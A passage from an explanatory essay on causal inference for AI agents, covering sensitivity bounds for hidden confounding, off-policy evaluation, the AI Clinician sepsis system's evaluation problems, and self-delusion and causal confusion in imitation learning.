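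The agent can find the range of effects for a given L by reweighting the log. If L is 4, each restarted server had between a 20% and an 80% chance of a restart, so it represents between 1.25 and 5 servers. Together, the 500 restarted servers must represent all 1,000. The recovery rate is lowest when the 295 servers that recovered get the smallest weight, 1.25, and so represent about 369 servers, or 36.9%. The 205 that failed then represent about 3.1 servers each, which is below the limit of 5. The rate is highest when the failures get the smallest weight. They then represent about 256 servers, which leaves a recovery rate of 74.4%.

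For servers left alone, the same calculation gives 48.8% to 86.3%. The effect of restarting is between 36.9 − 86.3 = −49.4 and 74.4 − 48.8 = +25.6 percentage points.

The lower figure is possible because some set of faults would produce it. Suppose 36.9% of servers recover whether or not they are restarted, 13.7% never recover, and 49.4% recover only if left alone. If operators restart 80% of the first group, 20% of the second and 36% of the third, the resulting log is exactly the one the agent has, and each group's odds of being restarted stay within the limit of 4.

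| Limit on L | Recovery if all restarted | Recovery if none restarted | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 78% | −19 |
| 1.5 | 49.2% to 65.8% | 72.5% to 81.7% | −32.5 to −6.7 |
| 2 | 44.3% to 69.3% | 67% to 83.5% | −39.3 to +2.3 |
| 4 | 36.9% to 74.4% | 48.8% to 86.3% | −49.4 to +25.6 |
| No limit | 29.5% to 79.5% | 39% to 89% | −59.5 to +40.5 |

(When L is small, the upper limit on the weights also matters. At L = 2, no server can represent more than three.)

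The range first reaches zero when L is about 1.9, which is the strength of confounding in the earlier rival model where restarts do nothing. In that model, 315 faults would end in failure with or without a restart, and operators restarted 205 of them and left 110 alone, for odds of 1.86. So if a hidden factor could nearly double the odds of a restart, the agent can't conclude that restarts do harm.

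Other measures express the same idea on different scales. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's E-value (2017) uses risk ratios. If one group's rate is R times the other's, with R above 1, the E-value is

R + √(R(R − 1))

A hidden confounder could explain away the whole difference if its risk ratios with both the action and the outcome were at least as large as the E-value. In the log, recovery was 78/59 = 1.32 times as common without a restart, which gives an E-value of about 2.0. Fault severity is strong enough, because severe faults were four times as common among restarted servers, and mild faults were three times as likely as severe ones to recover without a restart. But the E-value depends on whether the agent compares rates of recovery or failure. In the same log, failure was 41/22 = 1.86 times as common with a restart, which gives an E-value of 3.1.

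Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020), measure a confounder's strength by the share of variation it explains in a regression. To cancel the 19-point loss, a hidden confounder would have to explain about 19% of the variation in restarts and 19% of the remaining variation in recovery. Severity explains 36% and 21%, respectively. Their method also compares the hidden confounder with recorded ones. If server age explained 2% of each, the hidden confounder would have to explain more than nine times as much as age does. This comparison would give the agent false reassurance, because age is a poor stand-in for what the operators were looking at.

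### Is the limit just a guess?

One objection to sensitivity analysis is that it replaces one untestable assumption with another. L can't be determined from the log, because three models with different values of L fit the log equally well. L is 1 in the model where operators toss a coin, 1.9 in the model where restarts do nothing, and 4 in the model where operators mostly restart severe faults.

One common way to choose L is to measure how much the odds of treatment change when the analyst leaves out each recorded variable in turn, and assume that the hidden factor is no stronger. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. In the server example, it can make L too small. Suppose the log records the temperature alarm from the proxy example but not severity. Leaving out the alarm changes the odds of a restart by a factor of about 2.1. But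 operators restart 80% of servers with severe faults and no alarm, while the restart rate in the log for all servers without an alarm is only 32%. For those severe faults, the true odds of a restart are 8.5 times the estimated odds.

Jin and colleagues also calibrate the limit L with an instrument, raising it until the lower end of the range is at least as low as the instrument's lower bound. With the rota as the instrument, this gives L = 2.4 and a range of about −43 to +8 points, which excludes the true effect of 12.5. If the agent trusts the rota, it should use the rota's bounds directly.

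Asking the operators seems better. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, suggest consulting the people who made the decisions, such as doctors. An operator may not know how much restarts help on average, but she may well know that she restarts about four in five of the bad cases and one in five of the others, which is enough to calculate L.

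Instead of choosing L, the agent can report the value at which its conclusion would change. Its owners then only have to judge whether operators could be that selective. For restarts, a conclusion that changes at 1.9 should worry anyone who has watched operators diagnose a fault, whereas one that changes only at 50 would be hard to dismiss. This still requires a guess, but it is easier to argue about how operators behave than about an unexplained claim that there is no hidden confounding.

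### From a range to a decision

The agent must still decide whether to restart the next server that fails. Suppose it accepts L = 4. Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case. It favours leaving servers alone, which has a worst-case recovery rate of 48.8%, compared with 36.9% for restarting them. Minimax regret chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best alternative. Restarting every server could lose up to 49.4 points and leaving them all alone up to 25.6, so this rule also favours leaving them alone. The actual recovery rate for servers left alone is only 60%.

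A third rule is to keep the existing arrangement unless a change is certain to improve on it. In the log, 68.5% of servers recover when operators decide. Neither restarting everything nor restarting nothing is certain to beat that, so the agent should leave the operators in charge. It would make the same choice under maximin or minimax regret if it included the operators among its options. The agent can't match their recovery rate by imitating them, because it can't see severity. If it restarted a random half of the servers, the same share that the operators restart, about 66% would recover.

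The rules can also disagree. Suppose sensitivity analyses of two other repairs give these results.

| | Clearing the cache | Reloading the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the repair | 45% to 85% | 55% to 80% |
| Recovery without it | 55% to 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Effect, in points | −15 to +30 | −15 to +30 |
| Maximin | Leave alone | Repair |
| Minimax regret | Repair | Repair |
| Repair only if certain to help | Leave alone | Leave alone |

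Although the two effects have the same range, maximin gives different answers because it compares only the lowest recovery rates. Minimax regret favours both repairs because they could gain up to 30 points and lose only 15. If the agent may randomise, repairing a random two thirds of the servers reduces the largest possible average loss to 10 points. The choice between the rules depends on whether the owners fear breaking something that works more than missing an improvement.

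Kallus and Zhou build the cautious rule into a learning algorithm. It searches for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over a baseline, such as a hospital's current standard of care. If the true confounding is within the chosen limit, the learned policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. They tested it on partly simulated data from the Women's Health Initiative, the hormone therapy study described earlier. Methods that assumed no hidden confounding learned harmful policies, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

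*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) derives the cautious rule for each kind of case. The agent departs from the baseline only where every effect in the range has the same sign.

Such a guarantee only compares the agent with the baseline. If the owners chose "never restart" as the baseline, the agent could meet the guarantee and still let more servers fail than the operators did. The guarantee can also make the agent so cautious that it never departs from the baseline. To reduce this problem, Kallus and Zhou offer a version with a budget, which allows strong confounding in some cases but limits the total.

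Accounting for hidden confounding can lead to treating more people or fewer. Jin and colleagues reanalysed data on Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor families. A standard method recommended enrolling no children, while their robust method gave priority to those with low family incomes and less educated mothers. For a job-training programme, the standard method recommended training nearly everyone, and the robust method became more selective as it allowed for stronger confounding.

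### Many decisions in a row

These ranges widen quickly when an agent takes several actions in a row. Suppose operators decide ten times whether to restart a server, and restart it half the time at each step, whatever has happened so far. Only one record in 1,024 then shows the result of ten restarts. Without further assumptions, the range of possible success rates for always restarting is over 99.9 percentage points wide.

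Even when confounding is limited at each step, it can produce a large bias over many steps. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which actions have no effect. A hidden coin flip decides whether an episode ends well and slightly changes the odds of each action. With Γ = 2, the decision-maker takes the action 59% of the time in good episodes and 41% of the time in bad ones. After ten steps, the episodes where they took the action every time are 32 times as likely to be good as bad. An agent would conclude that always taking the action leads to success 97% of the time and never taking it only 3%.

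The problem is much smaller if a hidden factor affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues use the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay antibiotics when a patient arrives, but afterwards staff mostly follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The researchers simulated such patients with confounding of strength 5 in the first decision. Using their bounds, they could still conclude that starting antibiotics was better than not starting them for any assumed strength up to 5.6. With simpler bounds, they could conclude this only up to 1.75.

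Other work restricts how the hidden factors behave over time. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) assumes they vary independently from one period to the next, and uses knowledge of how the system works to get tighter lower bounds. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives the tightest bounds for a process that continues indefinitely, but these are hard to compute exactly.

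### Learning to act on the worst case

Recent work in reinforcement learning applies Manski's reasoning at every step. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a lower limit on the value of an action a in situation s:

P(a | s) × (average reward + value of what followed)
+ (1 − P(a | s)) × (lowest possible reward + value of the worst next situation)

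Here P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took that action in that situation. For a single restart decision, the formula gives 0.5 × 59% + 0.5 × 0 = 29.5%, the same as Manski's lower bound. The algorithm needs no sensitivity parameter because it assumes the worst possible outcome wherever the demonstrator didn't take the action.

They tested it on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner couldn't see the opponent, so centre shots looked better than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the robust algorithm averaged 1.04. Three versions of a standard algorithm, two of which learned from the same demonstrations, scored between 0.09 and 0.13.

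This large gap probably overstates the benefit of handling confounding. Training stopped after a million steps, but the standard algorithm that learned by playing usually began to improve only after about three million. The researchers also masked parts of the screen that a player often doesn't need in order to win. Because the formula gives low values to actions that the demonstrator rarely took, some of the gain may come from imitating a good player. The theory also assumes that hidden factors are independent from one step to the next, but an opponent's position in Pong carries over between frames.

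Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so a demonstrator almost never makes exactly the movement that the agent is considering. In *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Zhang and Bareinboim replace the exact match with a neural network that classifies whether a movement looks like the demonstrator's. They use the lowest of several learned value estimates as the worst case. Across 25 robot-arm tasks in which the learner had only camera images, average success was about 1.2 times that of the same method without these changes. Using more value estimates often made the agent too pessimistic and lowered its success rate. These results show that the technique is useful, but it lacks the theory's guarantee because the lowest of a few learned estimates isn't a proven bound.

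*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) provides a clearer test, because the hidden information in its tasks affects success. In one maze, a short route crosses three patches of swamp that each trap the agent 30% of the time. The demonstrator can see the swamp and waits until each patch is safe, so the short route looks reliable in the records. An agent that can't see the swamp gets through with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Three of the four standard methods took the short route and succeeded 35% of the time, and the fourth did worse. The robust method took a longer, safe route and succeeded every time.

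In a harder task with a simulated four-legged robot and falling rocks, the robust method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the best standard method. But for this task, the robust method also had records of collisions from some crossings that the researchers forced when the demonstrator would have waited. In all three tasks, it also learned from a second set of records showing where less skilled behaviour ended up, such as in lava. An agent with records of only an expert's successes would need another source of information about the worst case.

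## Are an agent's own logs safer than records of other people's actions?

An agent can learn more from a log of its own choices than from the operators' log, because it can know everything that went into each choice. Suppose the server agent has taken over. It can't see severity, but it can see the temperature alarm, which goes off in 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones. It restarts a random 70% of servers with an alarm and a random 30% of those without. Its log then shows these recovery rates:

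| | Restarted | Left alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 59% | 42% | +17 points |
| No alarm | 86% | 78% | +8 points |
| All faults | 67.1% | 67.2% | −0.1 points |

The bottom row still misleadingly suggests that restarts do nothing, because servers with alarms get more restarts and also have worse faults. But each alarm group contains half the faults, so averaging 17 and 8 gives the right answer, 12.5 points.

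When the agent adjusted the operators' log for the same alarm, restarts still seemed to lower recovery by about 11 points. The operators could see severity, so among servers with the same alarm reading, they restarted more of the worse ones. The agent chose restarts using only the alarm and a random number, so among servers with the same reading, its restarts were unrelated to severity.

### When seeing equals doing

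Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, build a general argument on the earlier rule that it is enough to adjust for all of an action's direct causes. If x includes them all, then

P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a)

In a causal model, the probability of a complete record is a product of factors, one for each variable. Intervening on an action changes only the action's factor, which is its probability given its direct causes. When those causes are held fixed, this factor is the same for every record being compared, so it cancels.

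For this to work with an agent's log, four things must be true:

- The agent chose using only inputs that the log contains, plus a random draw unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.
- The log contains those inputs as they stood at the moment of choice.
- Every action under comparison had some chance of being chosen.
- The logged action is the one that actually took place.

The log can store the agent's probability of choosing each action instead of storing the inputs. Among faults where the agent had the same chance of restarting, whether it restarted is effectively random, whatever produced that chance. This saves a lot of space when the input is a very long text.

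The safety of either kind of record depends on whether the learner has the information behind each choice, not on who made it. Schulte and Poupart call this condition observation-equivalence. In their example, a hockey player knows that she is injured, but her coach doesn't. Her injury affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores, so the coach can misjudge the effect of shooting by watching her, while she can learn it correctly from her own shots.

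Some researchers count records of other people's Go games as safe to learn from because both players can see the whole board. That seems right for predicting the next position, but less so for predicting who wins. Strong players choose different moves than weaker players and also play the rest of the game better, so a move can look good because strong players tend to play it.

An agent can also use its own log to answer some counterfactual questions. It can estimate what would have happened to a server it restarted if it had left the server alone, as long as the estimate doesn't use what happened after the restart. To take into account that the server stayed down, the agent needs a fuller causal model, for the same reason that even perfect experiments couldn't settle such questions.

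Schulte and Poupart's argument depends on an agent being aware of the causes of its own actions. For a software agent, this is true only if its developers log those causes.

### How an agent's log can go wrong

Suppose the agent reads a 200-line report before deciding on a restart, and near the top an operator mentions a grinding noise. If the agent's log keeps only the last 50 lines, it omits the noise that influenced the decision, so it has the same kind of gap as the operators' log.

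Tools can create such gaps too. An agent might query a monitoring system, act on the reply, and log only the query. Repeating the query later might not recover the reply, because the restart or something else may have changed the reading.

When operators override an agent, their unrecorded reasons again influence which actions are taken. Suppose the agent proposes a restart for a random half of all faults. Operators approve every proposal for a severe fault but cancel half of the proposals for mild faults. Recovery is then 65% among restarted servers and 66% among the rest, so restarts look slightly harmful.

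If the log also contains the agent's proposals, the agent can use them as an instrumental variable. Servers recover 71.25% of the time when it proposes a restart and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Proposals raise the restart rate by 75 percentage points, so restarting raises the recovery rate by 11.25 / 0.75 = 15 percentage points for the servers that operators allow it to restart.

Many AI systems also use a router, a program that decides which model handles each request. Suppose a router sends severe faults to a large model, which restarts a random 80% of them, and mild faults to a small model, which restarts a random 20%. Neither model's choices are confounded. But if the developers pool the two logs without the models' names, the result is identical to the operators' original log, and restarts appear to cause a 19-point drop. With the names included, the agent can compare restarts within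 each model and recover the 12.5-point gain.

Routing also makes it hard to compare models. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that if harder queries go to a larger model, a simple comparison may wrongly suggest that the larger model is worse. They say it is an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to correct for this. A developer who runs the router can avoid the problem in future logs by recording everything the router used to choose a model, or the probability of choosing each one. A researcher working from someone else's old logs may be unable to correct for it.

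Filtering can bias a log even if every action in it was chosen at random. If developers keep only successful runs as training examples, every action in the log appears to work every time. Frauen and colleagues note that often only some outputs are rated, and that the ratings may come from another model with its own biases. If that model gives long answers inflated ratings, collecting more of its ratings won't remove the bias.

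Developers can prevent most of these problems by saving the information that would otherwise be missing, since it exists in digital form when the agent acts. If they don't, the agent may have to use the bounds and sensitivity analyses described earlier.

### Evaluating a policy without running it

Off-policy evaluation estimates from a log how well a different policy would have done. Let μ be the behaviour policy, which produced the log, and let π be the new policy. Run i earned a total reward of Rᵢ, and hₜ is everything recorded before step t. The importance-weighting estimate of the new policy's value, from n runs, is

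V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

A run counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it than the old one was.

Suppose the server agent wants to know what would happen if it restarted a server only when the alarm went off. In a thousand faults from its own log, 350 had an alarm and a restart, and 350 had neither. In each of these 700 cases, the agent had a 70% chance of choosing as it did, so each counts as 1/0.7 faults. The other 300 get zero weight because the new policy would not have made those choices.

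About 479.5 of the 700 matching servers recovered, and 479.5 / 0.7 = 685, so the new policy would recover 68.5% of servers. That is slightly better than the 67.2% the agent achieved while producing the log, but worse than the 72.5% it would get by restarting every server.

The doubly robust form adds a model, Q(h, a), that predicts the total reward from a given step onwards if the agent takes action a and then follows π. The calculation starts at the last step of each run and works backwards:

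Dₜ = V(hₜ) + [π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)] × [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q(hₜ, aₜ)]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, V(hₜ) is the average of Q over the actions that π might choose, and D is zero after the last step. The estimate is the average first-step value of D across all runs. As in the single-action version, the last bracket corrects for the model's error.

The estimate still needs only the model or the probabilities to be right, and an agent can look up the probabilities in its own log. A bad model therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. This matters because a model can predict well what follows the logged actions and still misjudge the alternatives, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* The operators' log doesn't provide this protection because it records neither the probabilities nor severity.

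### No alternatives, or too many steps

None of this helps if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose it restarts every server with an alarm and no others. Its log then contains no server with an alarm that was left alone, so the formula would have to divide by zero to evaluate leaving one alone. A language model that always picks its most probable output creates the same problem. The exception is a rule with a threshold, where the agent can compare cases just above and just below it, as in the birthday-cutoff study.

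Long tasks are hard to learn about from logs even when every logged choice was random. Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps. The chance that a run matches a particular plan throughout is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so an agent with a million logged runs would have only about one that followed the plan.

A policy close to the logged one is much easier to evaluate. If the logged policy had followed each step of the 20-step plan with 95% probability, about 36% of runs would match the whole plan. Frequent rewards also help, because a reward at the first step depends only on the first action, while a single reward at the end requires the whole sequence to match.

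Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, also describes newer estimators that use marginalised ratios, which weight each situation by how often the new policy would reach it instead of weighting whole histories. An agent can then piece together a 20-step plan from runs that each match only part of it. But this requires the recorded situation to capture everything about the past that still matters. If a server's recent overheating affects its recovery and the log contains only its current temperature, the agent may wrongly combine runs in which the server would recover differently.

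### The greedy casino

Sometimes an agent should record what it was inclined to do as well as what it did. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino that has two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Drunkenness and the blinking lights together determine which machine a gambler prefers, although the gamblers don't realise this. The machines detect both and adjust their chances of paying out.

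| Gambler and lights | Preferred machine | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who play the machine they prefer win 15% of the time, whichever machine it is. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors recruit gamblers and assign each one a machine at random. In this test, both machines pay out 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

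The two machines look equally good in both the casino's records and the inspectors' experiment. But a gambler who notices which machine she is about to play, and then plays the other, wins 45% of the time.

The researchers simulated 1,000 plays with three learning algorithms. The standard one ignored the gambler's inclination and fell about 150 wins short of the best strategy. The second treated the inclination as an extra input and fell 11 wins short. The third was also given, at the start, the rate at which gamblers win when they follow their inclination, and it fell about one win short.

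Drink and lights affect both the gambler's inclination and the payouts. The inclination is useful because it carries information about drink and lights even if the gambler doesn't know they matter. Schulte and Poupart's argument doesn't apply to these gamblers, because they don't know the causes of their own choices.

The server agent could use an operator's inclination in the same way. It could ask her whether she would restart the server, record her answer, and then flip a coin to decide whether to restart. It would find that restarts add 17 points of recovery when she says yes and 8 when she says no. If each restart disrupts users as much as losing 10 points of recovery, the agent should restart only when she says yes.

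An AI agent's first proposed action can also be informative if it depends on details that the log leaves out. Recording the proposal and then randomising whether to carry it out preserves some of that information. If the log already contains every input to the proposal, the proposal adds no information, though it may be a convenient summary.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a policy from other people's records is the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive care patients with sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with both but disagree about how much of each to give.

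*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system's developers trained it on 17,083 patients from a database of Boston hospital records. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states by the patient's condition. For each state, the system learned which doses seemed to give patients the best chance of survival.

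Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre in London, announced that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. It also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended. These results came entirely from past records, and no doctor had yet treated a patient on the system's advice.

Mortality can be lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations even if the recommendations are bad. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a similar system on patients from the same database and found the same pattern. They then tested two bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Mortality was again lowest where the doctors' doses were closest to the policy's.

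This is because sicker patients get larger doses and are more likely to die. The policies mostly recommended doses that were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a big gap between the recommended and actual doses usually meant that the patient was very ill.

Importance weighting also had problems. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, only about 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy would have chosen throughout their stay. Their stays averaged about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Never treating anyone scored best on one estimator, because the patients who got neither drug were the least ill.

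The learned policy was also unstable. In a simpler version with 100 states, Gottesman and colleagues sorted the patients again from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote this work.

Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician after finding that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this score reflected only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

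The reply shows that the AI Clinician hadn't simply learned to withhold drugs, but not that its estimated value was right. If the 750 states had captured how ill patients were, and enough very ill patients had gone untreated, the weights would have corrected for untreated patients being healthier. The absurd score for giving no drugs suggests that at least one of these conditions failed, and the AI Clinician's score came from the same method and data.

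The two sides could also disagree about how unusual the recommendations were. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the system from its published code and found 15 states where doctors chose it at most 1% of the time. In one of these, the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a substantial dose of vasopressor, while doctors most often gave 30 ml and no vasopressor. Doctors chose the recommended treatment in only 6 of 632 cases, so a few lucky recoveries could have made that treatment look best.

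One patient who passed through this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments. The policy would have restarted them at higher doses. The model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them first. A clinician can spot such mistakes by reading simulated cases, but subtler confounding could produce a recommendation that looks sensible.

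### Better evaluations and the missing trials

Researchers have continued to report large gains from past records. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, for example, estimated that its policy would raise survival by up to 10.03%. But such results can depend heavily on the evaluation method and the reward. *Position* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, found that changing either one could change which algorithm looked best, and that some algorithms did worse than choosing treatments at random.

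*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a convincing gain can disappear. Rhee used records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to train policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots. The reward combined patients' disability after three months with a penalty for early worsening. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on this scale, with a p-value of 0.0002. The E-value was about 18, which would normally mean only an extremely strong hidden confounder could explain the gain.

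Rhee then subtracted the part of each outcome that a model could predict from the patient's condition on arrival. The gain fell by three quarters to 0.0025, small enough for chance to explain. The reward had largely measured how ill patients were to begin with. This correction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the drop. The records did include severity, but the original evaluation seems to have adjusted for it poorly.

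Other information is missing from medical records because of how doctors work. A blood test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, and the order can be a sign that the doctor was concerned. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, observational records alone can't separate patients' biology from these decisions. Doctors may also withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Liao and colleagues warn that a policy that doesn't account for this may learn to withdraw treatment unsafely.

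Recent sepsis studies still rely on off-policy evaluation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested policies based on language models on records from Boston and Beijing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied how advice affects doctors, but estimated the value of the advice itself using importance weighting on 6,928 past patients. Zhao concludes that the field has produced many policies but little evidence about what happens when hospitals use them.

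No randomised trial of the AI Clinician appears to have reported results by late 2026. Its developers registered a small study at two London hospital trusts, *AI Clinician XP2*, which was due to run in 2023 with 64 participants, but the registry entry lists its status as unknown. According to MedPath, a clinical trials database, the study was designed to measure whether doctors agreed with the suggested doses and would change their prescriptions. Even a successful result would have shown only that doctors found the advice reasonable.

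Other trials provide some indirect evidence about the AI Clinician, which generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) notes that randomised trials comparing generous and restrictive use of fluids in sepsis found no difference in outcomes. A large benefit from giving everyone less fluid is therefore unlikely, but tailoring the dose to each patient, as the AI Clinician tried to do, could still help.

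A different kind of sepsis AI has been tested in a randomised trial. The tool gave doctors feedback on whether they were following a standard US treatment protocol, rather than learning doses from past outcomes. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 82.9% of doctors with the tool complied with the protocol, compared with 70.1% of those without it. The trial found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days, but with 301 patients it was too small to rule out a modest one.

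## Do models trained on text, video and demonstrations learn what actions do?

Language models and many robots learn from records of people's behaviour by predicting what comes next. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by having it do what it predicts a person would have done. This often works well, but if the people in the records had information that the model lacks, the model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

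### Mistaking an action for a clue

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and illustrates it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of her games, which show the box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew beforehand. It learns, correctly, that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

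Then the model plays the game itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is 50%. It would have made the same prediction after picking box 2.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box the player opens, and o what the player finds. A model that conditions on its own action updates its beliefs like this:

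P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. That is good evidence when the expert chooses, but the model chose without knowing θ. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to keep conditioning on observations while treating the model's own actions as interventions, which removes the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

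The model now gives each location a probability of one half until it opens the box. If the box contains a frog, the model gives the other box a probability of one. The model needs information about the causal order to apply this remedy. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the choice really would reveal where the prize was.

An agent that copied the server operators could make the same mistake. It can't see severity, so it restarts a random half of the servers. Of the servers that operators restarted, 80% had severe faults, so after each of its own restarts the agent acts as if the fault had an 80% chance of being severe. The true chance is 50%. The agent expects a 59% chance of recovery, when the true chance is 72.5%. If operators usually call an engineer after restarting a server with a severe fault, the agent will also call one for many mild faults.

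Over many steps, the error can reinforce itself. *Shaking the foundations* compares the two rules on a set of slot machines, with three runs of twenty plays for each rule. It uses a model of an expert who knows which machine pays best but sometimes plays another. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it tended to repeat them, and in two runs it settled mainly on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly playing the best one.

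In a conversation, a language model's own words are actions and the user's words are observations. Suppose a model writes a fault report in the style of an experienced engineer. Engineers rarely write that a disk is failing unless they have tested it. The model might write that the disk is failing because such reports often include that claim, then treat the claim as a finding and recommend a new disk. If a developer trains the next model on the report, that model learns the same unfounded claim. The danger is smaller when the conversation already contains the test results, because the model's own sentence then adds little information.

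*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) demonstrates self-delusion using a padlock with a 15-digit binary code. The model can learn at most the first ten digits from the training records. When it acts by prediction, it fills in the last five and behaves as though it had solved the game. If those five digits are random, its guess is right only one time in 32. Further training on the model's own outputs reduced the delusion, probably because entering a digit no longer indicates that it is correct.

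Ortega and colleagues propose another way to train such a model, called counterfactual teaching. The model takes an action, and an expert who knows the hidden information reveals what she would have done in its place. The model learns from her answer, but the task continues from its own action. This requires a live expert, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed a different choice. Switching to a recording in which someone made the model's choice doesn't help, because that person may have faced a different hidden situation. More recordings wouldn't fix this, and Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open.

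### Copying the wrong cue

Imitation can also fail when the records contain everything that the expert used. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes and stays on while she brakes. The network can predict most of her braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A network without the dashboard in its input has to use the road, and drives better.

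This problem, known as causal confusion, can make a worse driver look better in the usual test on recorded driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, where networks that saw the car's recent path predicted human driving on held-out recordings more accurately than networks that didn't. But when they drove, they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. In the researchers' own test with Pong, showing the previous action on the screen also improved predictions but lowered game scores.

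*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts causal confusion and self-delusion in one framework, in which the road hazard causes both the braking and the light. Shao points out that the two differ in practice because studies of causal confusion usually assume the observations include the real cause. The network could have found the pedestrian in the image, but looking at the boxes could not have revealed the prize.

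De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. They either ask the expert what she would do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets, or run the network on different subsets and compare its scores. Both methods require information that the recordings don't contain.

### Learning to experiment by reading

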